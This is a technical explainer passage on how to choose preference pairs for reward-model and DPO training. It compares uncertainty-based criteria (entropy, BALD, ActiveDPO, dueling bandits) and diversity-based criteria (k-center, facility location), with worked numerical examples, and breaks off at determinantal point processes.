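# Influence, diversity and uncertainty as criteria for selecting preference data

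## Preference data and the selection problem

Preference data record which of two responses to a prompt a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator or another language model. Developers use these data late in training, when a language model can already write fluently, to make its answers more helpful, honest and safe. Labels cost money, training on them takes computing time, and some records train the model to give worse answers. Developers therefore often train on only part of the data they could have, and need a rule for selecting it. The main criteria are the model's uncertainty about a record, the diversity of the selected set, and a record's estimated influence on the trained model.

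### A preference pair

The unit of such data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses. An annotator labels one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asks how the US presidential election works. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests trying Google. The other is confident and well organised but contains wrong numbers. It puts the total number of electors at 270, which is actually the majority a candidate needs out of 538. The honest non-answer is the chosen response. Researchers at Anthropic wrote the pair by hand as a test, and the models that Bai and colleagues had trained to predict human preferences strongly favoured the wrong answer.

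### From preferences to rewards

To learn from such labels, a developer needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

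The difference between the rewards is the margin, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of 4 gives 0.98. At a margin of 2, annotators should still pick the lower-reward response about one time in eight, so under this model a surprising label need not be a mistake. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

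A reward model is a language model that a developer has adapted to output such a reward as a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by taking a model that could already write summaries and adding one layer that outputs a score. They then trained it to make the human choices probable, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

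where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A pair with a margin of 2 in the right direction contributes a loss of 0.13, and a pair with the same margin in the wrong direction contributes 2.13. The resulting scores can be fairly good probabilities. When Bai and colleagues plotted how often their models ranked a pair correctly against the margin, models trained only on helpfulness data followed the sigmoid curve closely, while models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly under-confident. The election pair is a reminder that this holds for responses like those in the training data, which all came from models.

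With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that score well.

### The DPO loss and the implicit reward margin

Reinforcement learning of this kind is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: a model that earns high reward without drifting far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before preference training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution:

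$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ exactly would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

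$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one leaves

$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

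$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response $y$. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward margin $m_\theta$ inside the sigmoid. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15. The margin is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and its sigmoid is 0.88, the same value as before but computed without a reward model.

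Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit margin is zero and cannot be used to rank pairs. Selecting by margin therefore requires a model that has already had some preference training. DPO also does some mild selection by itself. Its gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is 0.12 for a pair at margin 2 and 0.88 for a pair at margin −2. Pairs that the model ranks against the label therefore get the most weight, whether the model or the label is wrong.

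### Choosing K pairs out of N

Let the pool $D$ hold $N$ candidate pairs, and let the budget allow $K$ of them. Write $A(S)$ for the model that results from training on a subset $S$, and $M$ for the measure the developer cares about. The selection problem is to find

$$S^* = \underset{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = K}{\arg\max}\; M\big(A(S)\big)$$

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) frame the problem this way for pretraining text, and measure success by low loss on a set of target tasks. The loss used to train a model can differ from the measure used to evaluate it. For instance, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) defines the task as picking the subset for ordinary DPO training that does best on another objective, built from several separate kinds of preference.

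Training on every subset of the budgeted size and keeping the one that produces the best model is impractical for all but very small pools. Choosing 5 pairs from 10 takes 252 training runs, and choosing 10 from 100 takes about 17 trillion. For 6,000 pairs from 60,000, the number of runs has more than 8,000 digits.

Measuring pairs one at a time takes less computation but is still impractical at scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, note that finding each pair's effect by leaving it out takes one retraining per pair, plus one on the full set. The results would not add up anyway, because a pair's value depends on the other pairs in the set: the second of two near-copies adds little. Selection can also be hard when no large network has to be trained. *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection* (2026) proves that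 even a well-studied statistical version of the problem, choosing the subset that gives the most precise estimates of a model's parameters in the sense called D-optimal, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Faithful Data Selection* that selecting data would remain difficult even with unlimited computing power. They separate the question of whether a good subset exists from whether it can be identified. They construct classification problems in which a good subset always exists, but its contents depend on which rare cases will appear at test time. No selector can reliably find that subset without a validation set (held-out examples for checking) that is larger than the training set by an ever-growing factor.

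This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and it concerns classification rather than preferences. The guaranteed error is also tiny, never exceeding about 0.00002 by the formula in the theorem. So the result rules out a selector that finds the best subset on every problem, but it gives little reason to think that real preference data are that hard. The number of possible subsets is the more pressing obstacle, and it is why practical methods replace the true objective with a score that is quick to compute.

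### Before or after the label

The information a selection score can use depends on when the selection happens. In selection before labelling, also called active learning, the developer has prompts and responses but no labels, and decides which pairs to send to annotators. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes the usual loop. A model trained on a small labelled set scores the unlabelled pool, annotators label as many of the highest-scoring pairs as the budget allows, and the developer retrains the model on everything labelled so far. The score can use the text, the model's internal representation of it and the model's predicted rewards. It can also use the size of the margin between the two responses' predicted rewards, but nobody knows before labelling whether the model favours the response that annotators will prefer.

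In pruning after labelling, the developer chooses which of the labelled pairs to train on. The labels give the margin a sign, since it is now the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A negative margin means that the model gives a higher reward to the response the annotator rejected. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, uses an already aligned model to compute the implicit reward margin of every labelled pair, ranks the pairs from smallest margin to largest, and keeps those below a threshold for DPO or reward model training.

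The election pair looks very different before and after labelling. Suppose a reward model favours the fluent wrong answer by a margin of 3. Before labelling, the model gives that answer a 95% chance of being preferred, so a rule that selects uncertain pairs would skip it. After labelling, the signed margin is −3 and the pair has one of the highest losses in the pool. A loss that high could come from a bad label that should be thrown out or a valuable correction that should be kept. Here it comes from a correction, but the margin alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

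The savings also differ. Selection before labelling saves annotators' fees. Pruning happens after those fees are spent, but it can save training time and remove pairs that harm training.

### Fixed datasets and online collection

In the simplest case, the pool is a fixed, or offline, dataset. Its responses often come from models other than the one being trained, and they don't change during training. In online collection, the current model writes the responses. Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the loop for online DPO in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. At each step, the model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, a selection rule picks some of the possible pairs, a judge labels them, and the model takes a DPO step before moving to the next batch.

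Much real data collection falls between the two. Stiennon and colleagues sent large batches of comparisons to their labellers and retrained on the accumulated data between batches. In the last phase of their project, Bai and colleagues gave annotators newly trained models roughly every week for about five weeks.

The distinction between online and fixed pools matters because the pairs a developer selects online change the model, and therefore the responses available for later selection. Online responses also come from the model being trained, whereas many pairs in a fixed dataset may show mistakes that this model would never make. A selection rule that is useful because it removes such pairs will help less online.

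### Three criteria and a baseline

Uncertainty-based methods choose pairs for which the model cannot confidently predict the preferred response. Diversity-based methods choose a set of pairs that differ from one another and together represent the pool. Influence-based methods choose pairs that are estimated to lower the model's validation loss if it trains on them.

Each of these has to beat the random baseline, a subset of the same size drawn uniformly from the same pool. Random selection takes almost no computation and on average reproduces the pool's mix of topics and difficulty, so it is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Engstrom and colleagues, working on pretraining text, found that two standard methods for picking documents similar to the target tasks did not reliably outperform random selection. The subsets need to be the same size because, if a selected tenth of a dataset does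 better than the whole, a random tenth might have done so too.

### The datasets and measures that recur

Research in this area often uses three datasets. The oldest is TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), for which Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Counts vary with the release, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists 93,000 training pairs.

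Bai and colleagues built Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset from crowdworkers' conversations with a model. At each turn, the crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The dataset contains about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so another careful reader would reverse a good share of the labels.

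*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 instead of people to label preference data. For each of 63,967 instructions, four models drawn at random from a group of 17 each wrote an answer, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield 340,025 pairs. Many experiments use a smaller "binarized" version with about 61,000 training pairs, which compares the highest-scoring answer to each instruction with one of the other three, chosen at random. This method already selects among the possible pairs, and it favours those with a clear winner.

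Researchers judge the outcome in two main ways. For a reward model, they report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Cui and colleagues' best reward model averaged 71.0% over four human-labelled datasets, though 100% is not a sensible target when labels are as noisy as those above. For a language model, they report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, now usually another model, prefers its response to that of a fixed opponent. Oh and colleagues also track accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training for the judge's preferences reduces general ability.

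A win rate depends on the judge's instructions as well as on the two models. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from a competing reinforcement-learning method. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Changing only the judge's prompt moved the result by seven points, so a smaller gap between two selection rules deserves some suspicion.

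## The case for choosing pairs the model is uncertain about

A label is worth buying if it changes the model. If a model gives one response a 98% chance of winning and the annotator picks that response, the developer has paid for a label that teaches the model almost nothing. Supporters of uncertainty-based selection would rather buy labels for pairs whose outcome the model can't predict. The idea is older than large language models. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses it to decide which comparisons to send to a more capable judge model, and names two classic versions. One picks the examples on which a model is least confident, and the other trains a committee of models and picks the examples on which they disagree.

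We can quantify the argument with the Bradley-Terry loss, whose gradient weights each pair, as in DPO, by the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. If the model's probability $p$ that the first response wins is accurate, that response wins with probability $p$, giving the label a weight of $1-p$, and loses with probability $1-p$, giving it a weight of $p$. The average weight is therefore $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for an even pair and 0.04 for a pair at 98%. By this measure, a label on the even pair has about thirteen times the average weight of one on the predictable pair.

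### Predictive entropy

The usual measure of how unpredictable a label is is its predictive entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When entropy is measured in bits, its slope with respect to $p$ is $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is positive below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. Entropy therefore has a single peak at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 1 bit. A pair with a margin of 2 has an entropy of 0.53 bits, and a pair with a margin of 4 has 0.13 bits. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ depends only on the margin, so the pairs with the highest entropy are those with the smallest absolute margins. Any reward model can be used to find them, and it only has to score each response once.

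The weakness of entropy is that it doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks relevant data and readers who disagree. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 both to a pair of answers about Hungarian tax law, a subject missing from its training data, and to a pair of equally good poems about rain. A few dozen labels from people who know tax law would move the first prediction well away from 0.5, but a thousand labels on the poems would leave the second where it is because readers are evenly split.

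The model is uncertain about the tax pair because it lacks data, and more labels can reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Its uncertainty about the poems is aleatoric, which means it comes from real disagreement or noise, so more labels don't remove it. Both pairs have maximum entropy, so a developer who ranks by entropy alone could spend the whole budget on poems.

### Disagreement between models

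One way to isolate the epistemic part is to train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions will tend to agree where the data provide enough evidence and can differ where the data provide little, so the spread of the predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. On the poems, models with enough data would all predict close to 0.5, and the spread would be small.

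Training several full language models takes a lot of compute, so researchers use ensembles that need less. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps one pretrained language model frozen and feeds its representation of each response into several small networks, each of which outputs a reward. The average of these rewards is the reward estimate, and their standard deviation is the epistemic uncertainty. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) gets an ensemble from a single model by using dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. It runs the model several times and measures how much the log-probabilities vary.

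For a pair, the relevant spread is how much the margin between the two responses' scores varies across networks. Suppose one network scores the responses 5 and 3, and another scores them 1 and −1. Their scores for each response differ by 4 points, but both give the first response a 2-point lead, so a label on this pair would not help to choose between the networks.

### BALD

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) turns disagreement into a quantity of information. It comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), so preference data were one of its first uses. The score is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which is the amount by which learning the label should reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Entropy over millions of parameters is hard to compute, but mutual information is symmetric, so one can work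 with the label instead. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) writes the score for a pairwise comparison as

$$I(z;\theta) = H[z] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[z\mid\theta]\big]$$

where $z$ is the label and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The first term is the entropy of the prediction averaged over all plausible models. The second is the entropy that each model has by itself, averaged afterwards. Ranking by predictive entropy uses only the first term, as *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) points out. The second term subtracts the part that would remain even if one knew the right parameters, which is the aleatoric part.

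A small example shows the difference. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and they make the following predictions for two pairs:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Pair B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Predictive entropy is the same for pairs A and B. A label on pair A leaves the two models as plausible as before, whichever response wins, but if the first response wins pair B, the probability that model 1 is right rises from 50% to 90%. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses BALD to choose galaxies for people to classify, describes the condition for an informative label as "confident disagreement between possible models".

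BALD requires a probability distribution over models. The exact distribution is unavailable for a large network, so in practice people approximate it with an ensemble, and the quality of the score depends on how good that approximation is.

### Measuring uncertainty with the language model's gradients

An ensemble of reward models may not be uncertain about the same pairs as the language model being trained. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, tested whether this matters. They made two versions of a small model, Gemma-2B, by fine-tuning it on separate sets of example answers, then trained each version with DPO on each of three preference datasets. One dataset produced the highest win rate of the three for one version and the lowest for the other. They concluded that the uncertainty measure should come from the model being trained.

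Their method, ActiveDPO, starts from the implicit reward that DPO defines. For each candidate pair it computes the gradient of the reward of each response, that is, how the reward would change with each parameter, and subtracts one from the other:

$$\varphi = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2), \qquad u = \sqrt{\varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi}$$

The vector $\varphi$ is the direction in which a DPO update on this pair would move the parameters. The label determines only whether they move forwards or backwards along it, and how far. The matrix $V$ is the sum of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the pairs labelled so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse. The score $u$ is large when few labelled pairs have a $\varphi$ along a similar direction. For example, with just two parameters, suppose the pairs labelled so far make $V$ a diagonal matrix with entries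 100 and 1. A new pair whose $\varphi$ has unit length then scores 0.1 if $\varphi$ points along the first direction and 1 if it points along the second.

This score doesn't depend directly on the predicted probability. A pair with a large margin can score highest if it is unlike the pairs already labelled, while a near-tie that resembles them can score lowest. ActiveDPO therefore measures epistemic uncertainty. It also favours variety, because how new a pair is depends on which pairs have already been labelled.

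The theoretical support is an error bound. With high probability, the model's estimate of the margin between any two responses differs from the true margin by at most a constant times $u$, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. So where $u$ is small, the estimate must be close. The bound holds for very wide, fully connected networks, with bounded rewards, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a regularized version of the DPO loss. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, and Lin and colleagues say that one of the two results they would need to cover it has no general proof yet. The version they ran also departs from the theorem to save memory. It takes gradients only for a small set of added parameters, compresses them at random to 8,192 numbers and rescales them to unit length. Because of these differences, the bound is a good reason to try the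 score but doesn't guarantee anything about the experiments.

Those experiments used Reddit summaries and long-form question answering, with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and every method picked 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Models trained on ActiveDPO's choices generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on the choices of three other methods, including random selection, although in one setting the gap had nearly closed by the last round. Publicly available reward models both labelled the pairs and graded the trained models, so the results show that ActiveDPO needs few labels to learn a reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

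The rescaling step also helped on the question-answering data, though it made little difference on the summaries. Lin and colleagues' explanation for it is inconsistent, because they write in one place that longer responses have smaller gradients, so the raw score would favour short ones, and in another that longer responses have larger gradients.

ActiveDPO needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model for every candidate. This much computation makes sense when the annotators are experts paid by the hour, but much less sense when the annotator is another language model.

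### Preference labelling as a dueling bandit

Mehta and colleagues treat the choice of pairs as a dueling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. In their version, the learner picks the prompt as well as the two responses. The goal is to train a model that, even on its worst prompt, gives a response with a reward close to that of the best possible response.

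For that goal, uncertainty about two bad responses does no harm if a good one is available. The method therefore estimates each response's probability of beating a randomly drawn opponent, with upper and lower bounds. It then selects the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, where the value of the best response is least certain. At that prompt, it compares the response with the highest upper bound against a random opponent. Mehta and colleagues prove that if the reward is a linear function of $d$ features, the worst-case shortfall after $T$ labels shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

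The version for language models replaces the exact bounds with dropout estimates and draws opponents from the model before preference training. It tended to do better than uniform sampling late in training in tests on three models and four datasets. Mehta and colleagues describe these results as noisy because they could run only a few repetitions.

### A guarantee that favours near-ties

The bound in ActiveDPO concerns the size of the margin between two responses, but a reward model can rank them correctly without estimating that margin accurately. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) instead aims, with high probability, to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool, using as few labels as possible.

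Suppose the confidence interval around one pair's estimated margin runs from 1 to 5, and another pair's runs from −0.3 to 0.5. The second pair still needs labels because its interval contains zero, so either response could be the winner. The first pair's winner is already clear because its whole interval lies above zero. A rule that looks only at width would still send the first pair to the annotators, because its interval is five times as wide.

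This leads to a measure of how hard a given pool is:

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\;\frac{z^\top H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $z$ is a vector of features describing the difference between two responses, $\theta^*$ holds the true weights of those features, and $\lambda$ is the share of the labels that goes to each pair. $H$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's margin, and the denominator is the true margin squared. Halving a margin quadruples its ratio, so the best allocation gives more labels to the pairs that help resolve the closest ones.

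By the main theorem, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $\rho^*$, plus some further terms. Zhao and Jun call this guarantee instance-dependent because it reflects the margins in the actual pool, whereas earlier guarantees covered the worst possible pool. They also prove a lower bound for methods of this kind, and the $\rho^*$ term is within a constant factor of it, ignoring logarithms. By their formula, the factor is about 1.2 if no true margin exceeds 2, and about 7 if margins go up to 4.

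Their simplest case has $d$ unrelated pairs. All but one have a margin of 1, and the last has a tiny margin $\varepsilon$. A rule that selects pairs only by width spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to settle the last pair. A rule that stops labelling settled pairs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, the first rule needs about 10,000 labels and the second about 200, ignoring constants.

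For practical use, Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that scores each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus its absolute estimated margin. The score is positive only while the interval contains zero. They tested the rule on HH-RLHF by training a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out preferences better with this rule than with any of the five alternatives. Picking the pairs with the smallest margins started slowly and nearly caught up, while D-optimal design started well and then stalled.

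The objection to this approach is that getting the last few close pairs right may not matter to a developer who wants a model that gives good answers, since picking the worse of two nearly tied responses loses almost no reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a measure like the one in Mehta and colleagues has the opposite fault, because a reward model can identify the best response to every prompt and still confuse the second-best with the third. Which fault is worse depends on how the developer will use the reward model. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

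### What Muldrew and colleagues actually select

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes an often-cited two-stage method that selects prompts for uncertainty and then pairs for certainty. The first stage ranks prompts by the entropy of the language model's responses, estimated by sampling eight responses to each prompt and averaging their negative log-probabilities. A prompt scores highly if the model could answer it in many different ways. This differs from the entropy of the label, because a model can be unsure what to write and still clearly rank two finished responses. The second stage ranks pairs by what Muldrew and colleagues call the certainty of the implicit preference model.

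Later papers describe the second stage in opposite ways. Oh and colleagues describe it as picking the pairs with the largest absolute implicit reward margins. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it, in an appendix on baselines, as picking the pairs with the lowest certainty, which would be near-ties.

The first description matches the original paper. Muldrew and colleagues define certainty as the absolute difference between the two implicit rewards, and they prioritize pairs where it is large. They want to find pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly. The DPO gradient gives such pairs a weight close to 1, so they produce large corrections, and early in training the model should be wrong often enough for the search to be worthwhile.

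The mix-up makes it harder to interpret results. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests on grade-school maths problems, a baseline named preference certainty reached 37.3% accuracy, against 34.6% for random selection. This result favours choosing pairs with small margins if their code follows their appendix, but pairs with large margins if it follows the original method.

The gradient argument is weaker than it looks. A tied pair gets a weight of 0.5 whatever the label. Suppose the model gives its favourite a probability of $p$, above one half, and annotators reject that favourite a share $q$ of the time. The average weight is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $q$ is above one half. Large-margin pairs therefore get a higher average weight than near-ties only where the model is wrong more often than it is right. Muldrew and colleagues' histograms show that their rule selects many pairs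 on which the model is confidently wrong, but they never ran the opposite rule. Large-margin pairs may have helped for another reason, such as greater differences between the two responses.

They tested the method on film reviews and Reddit summaries, using models of about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as both annotator and judge. With 512 labelled summary pairs, the certainty rule reached a win rate of 60% against human-written summaries, and random selection reached 56%. Adding the entropy stage helped on one dataset but not consistently on the other, so they recommend certainty alone. The methods performed equally well after the first 128 labels, as one would expect, because implicit margins are all zero before training.

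The advantage may not last once the model improves. When Lin and colleagues ran the method, which they call APLP, on Llama-2-7B, it did well in the first round but later fell behind random selection. They suggest that a better-trained model is usually right about its large margins, so the rule selects pairs whose labels the model could have predicted. Oh and colleagues also found little advantage over random selection with newer models.

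### What the argument assumes

Methods that select for uncertainty need an estimate that is high where the model is likely to be wrong. Otherwise they skip confident mistakes like the one on the election pair. An ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model may not help, because the networks all receive the same representation. If that representation doesn't capture the error in the electoral count, they will all miss it.

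Xu and colleagues plan for this in their method for maths and science questions. They sample several answers to each question and treat agreement among them as confidence. Most of the confident cases go into training without a human check. But they send annotators some that look unlike questions the model has already answered correctly, because they expect to find consistent mistakes there.

The uncertainty must also be the kind that more labels can reduce. BALD and ActiveDPO are designed to target this kind, but ranking pairs by entropy or by the smallest margin is not. If the labels are as noisy as those in HH-RLHF, a large part of the entropy could be disagreement that no amount of labeling will remove.

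Near-ties need the most labels to resolve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a true lead of 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time. An annotation team that labelled this pair in isolation would need about 1,500 independent labels before a 95% confidence interval could be expected to exclude an even split, compared with about 14 for a lead of 1. Zhao and Jun allow repeated labels on the same pair and assume that no true lead is exactly zero, because their procedure would never finish on an exact tie. Developers usually buy one label per pair, so they have to rely on pairs that share features to make up for the lack of repeats. If annotators are also less careful when two responses look alike, the errors will be worst on the pairs these rules select most, though experiments are needed to show how far that happens in practice.

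### Why the top K are often near-copies

Retraining after every label is too slow, so developers label in batches. The simplest way to fill a batch is to score every pair with the current model and take the $K$ highest-scoring pairs. Muldrew and colleagues fill batches of 128 this way, and Mehta and colleagues also take the top pairs from a ranked list.

Two nearly identical pairs have nearly identical scores, so if one is in the top $K$, the other probably is too. Labelling the first would lower the uncertainty about the second, but the scores were computed before either was labelled. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that the usual way of using BALD in batches is equivalent to adding up the individual scores, as if no label repeated information from another.

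Suppose the pool contains pair B from the table and an exact copy of it. Each has a BALD score of 0.53 bits, so the scores add up to 1.06 bits. This sum overcounts the information, because there are only two models to choose between and identifying the right one takes just 1 bit. Together, the two labels provide 0.74 bits. The second label therefore adds 0.21 bits, about 40% of its individual score.

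Near-copies may not look alike to a reader, as a synthetic test by Zhao and Jun shows. In their pool of 100 pairs, 40 were close calls that all depended on one shared direction in feature space, and 60 were easier pairs pointing in many directions. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins put most of the labels into the shared direction. The intervals for many of the easy pairs stayed wide, and the method settled far fewer pairs than any other method tested, including random selection.

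One remedy is to update the scores while filling the batch. ActiveDPO adds each selected pair to the matrix $V$ immediately. It doesn't need to wait for the label because $\varphi$ doesn't depend on it. An exact copy of a pair that scored $u$ then scores $u/\sqrt{1+u^2}$, which is below 1 however large $u$ was. The gradients stay fixed until the next round of training, so the correction accounts for overlap between pairs but not for changes in the model. D-optimal design and BAL-PM, a Bayesian method for preference data, also reward variety within the batch.

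## The case for choosing pairs that differ from one another

Scoring each pair separately can't reveal near-copies, so supporters of diversity-based selection score the whole set. They choose a function $F(S)$ that is high when the selected pairs represent the pool well, and value a further pair $x$ by its marginal gain, $F(S \cup \{x\}) - F(S)$. A pair about Hungarian tax law has a much smaller gain in a set that already has forty such pairs than in a set with nothing on tax.

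Because models generalize, a label on one pair also changes the model's predictions for similar pairs. One label can therefore serve much of a group of them, and the next label is more useful in a group that has none. Coverage doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so a developer can use it before any preference training, and a model's misplaced confidence doesn't affect which pairs are selected. A coverage rule may well select the election pair if the set has nothing else on elections.

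To measure variety, a developer turns each pair into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is usually a language model's internal representation of the text, and computes distances or similarities between the vectors. Suppose the budget allows two pairs to be chosen from a pool of ten: six about Python programming, three about cooking, and one garbled by an encoding error. Every vector has length 1. The similarity (inner product) is 0.9 between two pairs on the same topic, 0.2 between a Python pair and a cooking pair, and 0 between the garbled pair and any other. The corresponding distances are 0.45, 1.26 and 1.41.

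### k-center

The k-center objective judges a set by the pair it represents worst. It asks for the $K$ pairs that minimize the largest distance from any pair in the pool to its nearest selected pair:

$$S = \underset{S' \subseteq D,\ |S'| = K}{\arg\min}\ \max_{i \in D}\ \min_{j \in S'} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of pair $i$. One can picture $K$ balls of equal radius centred on the selected pairs, with the aim of covering the pool using the smallest radius. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, use a greedy algorithm:

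1. Select any pair to start.
2. For every other pair, record the distance to the nearest selected pair.
3. Select the pair with the largest recorded distance.
4. Update the recorded distances and return to step 3 until the set holds $K$ pairs.

Starting from a Python pair, the algorithm picks the garbled pair next because it is the farthest away. It would not pick a cooking pair until the third pick.

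The greedy radius is never more than twice the best possible one. Let $r$ be the greedy radius, so some pair is at least $r$ from every selected pair. That pair and the $K$ selected ones are all at least $r$ apart, since the algorithm always took the farthest pair. If $K$ balls cover the pool, one of them contains two of these $K+1$ pairs, so its radius is at least $r/2$.

### Facility location

Facility location takes its name from the problem of siting warehouses near customers. It adds up how well the set represents every pair in the pool:

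$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in D}\ \max_{j \in S}\ \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

Selecting one Python pair gives a score of 6.1: 1 for itself, 0.9 for each of the other five Python pairs and 0.2 for each cooking pair. Adding a cooking pair raises the score to 8.3, while adding the garbled pair would raise it to 7.1 and a second Python pair only to 6.2. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) presents this objective as a way to avoid k-center's tendency to select outliers, because a remote pair contributes little to the total. The objective also puts small groups at a disadvantage, so a rare but important kind of request may get no labels if the budget is tight.

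It also takes more computation. A straightforward implementation compares every pair in the pool with every other pair, which means computing about 1.8 billion similarities for 60,000 pairs. Greedy k-center compares the pool only with the selected pairs, so choosing 6,000 of them means computing about 360 million distances.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability distribution over subsets that makes sets of similar items unlikely:

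$$P(S) \propto \det(L_S)$$

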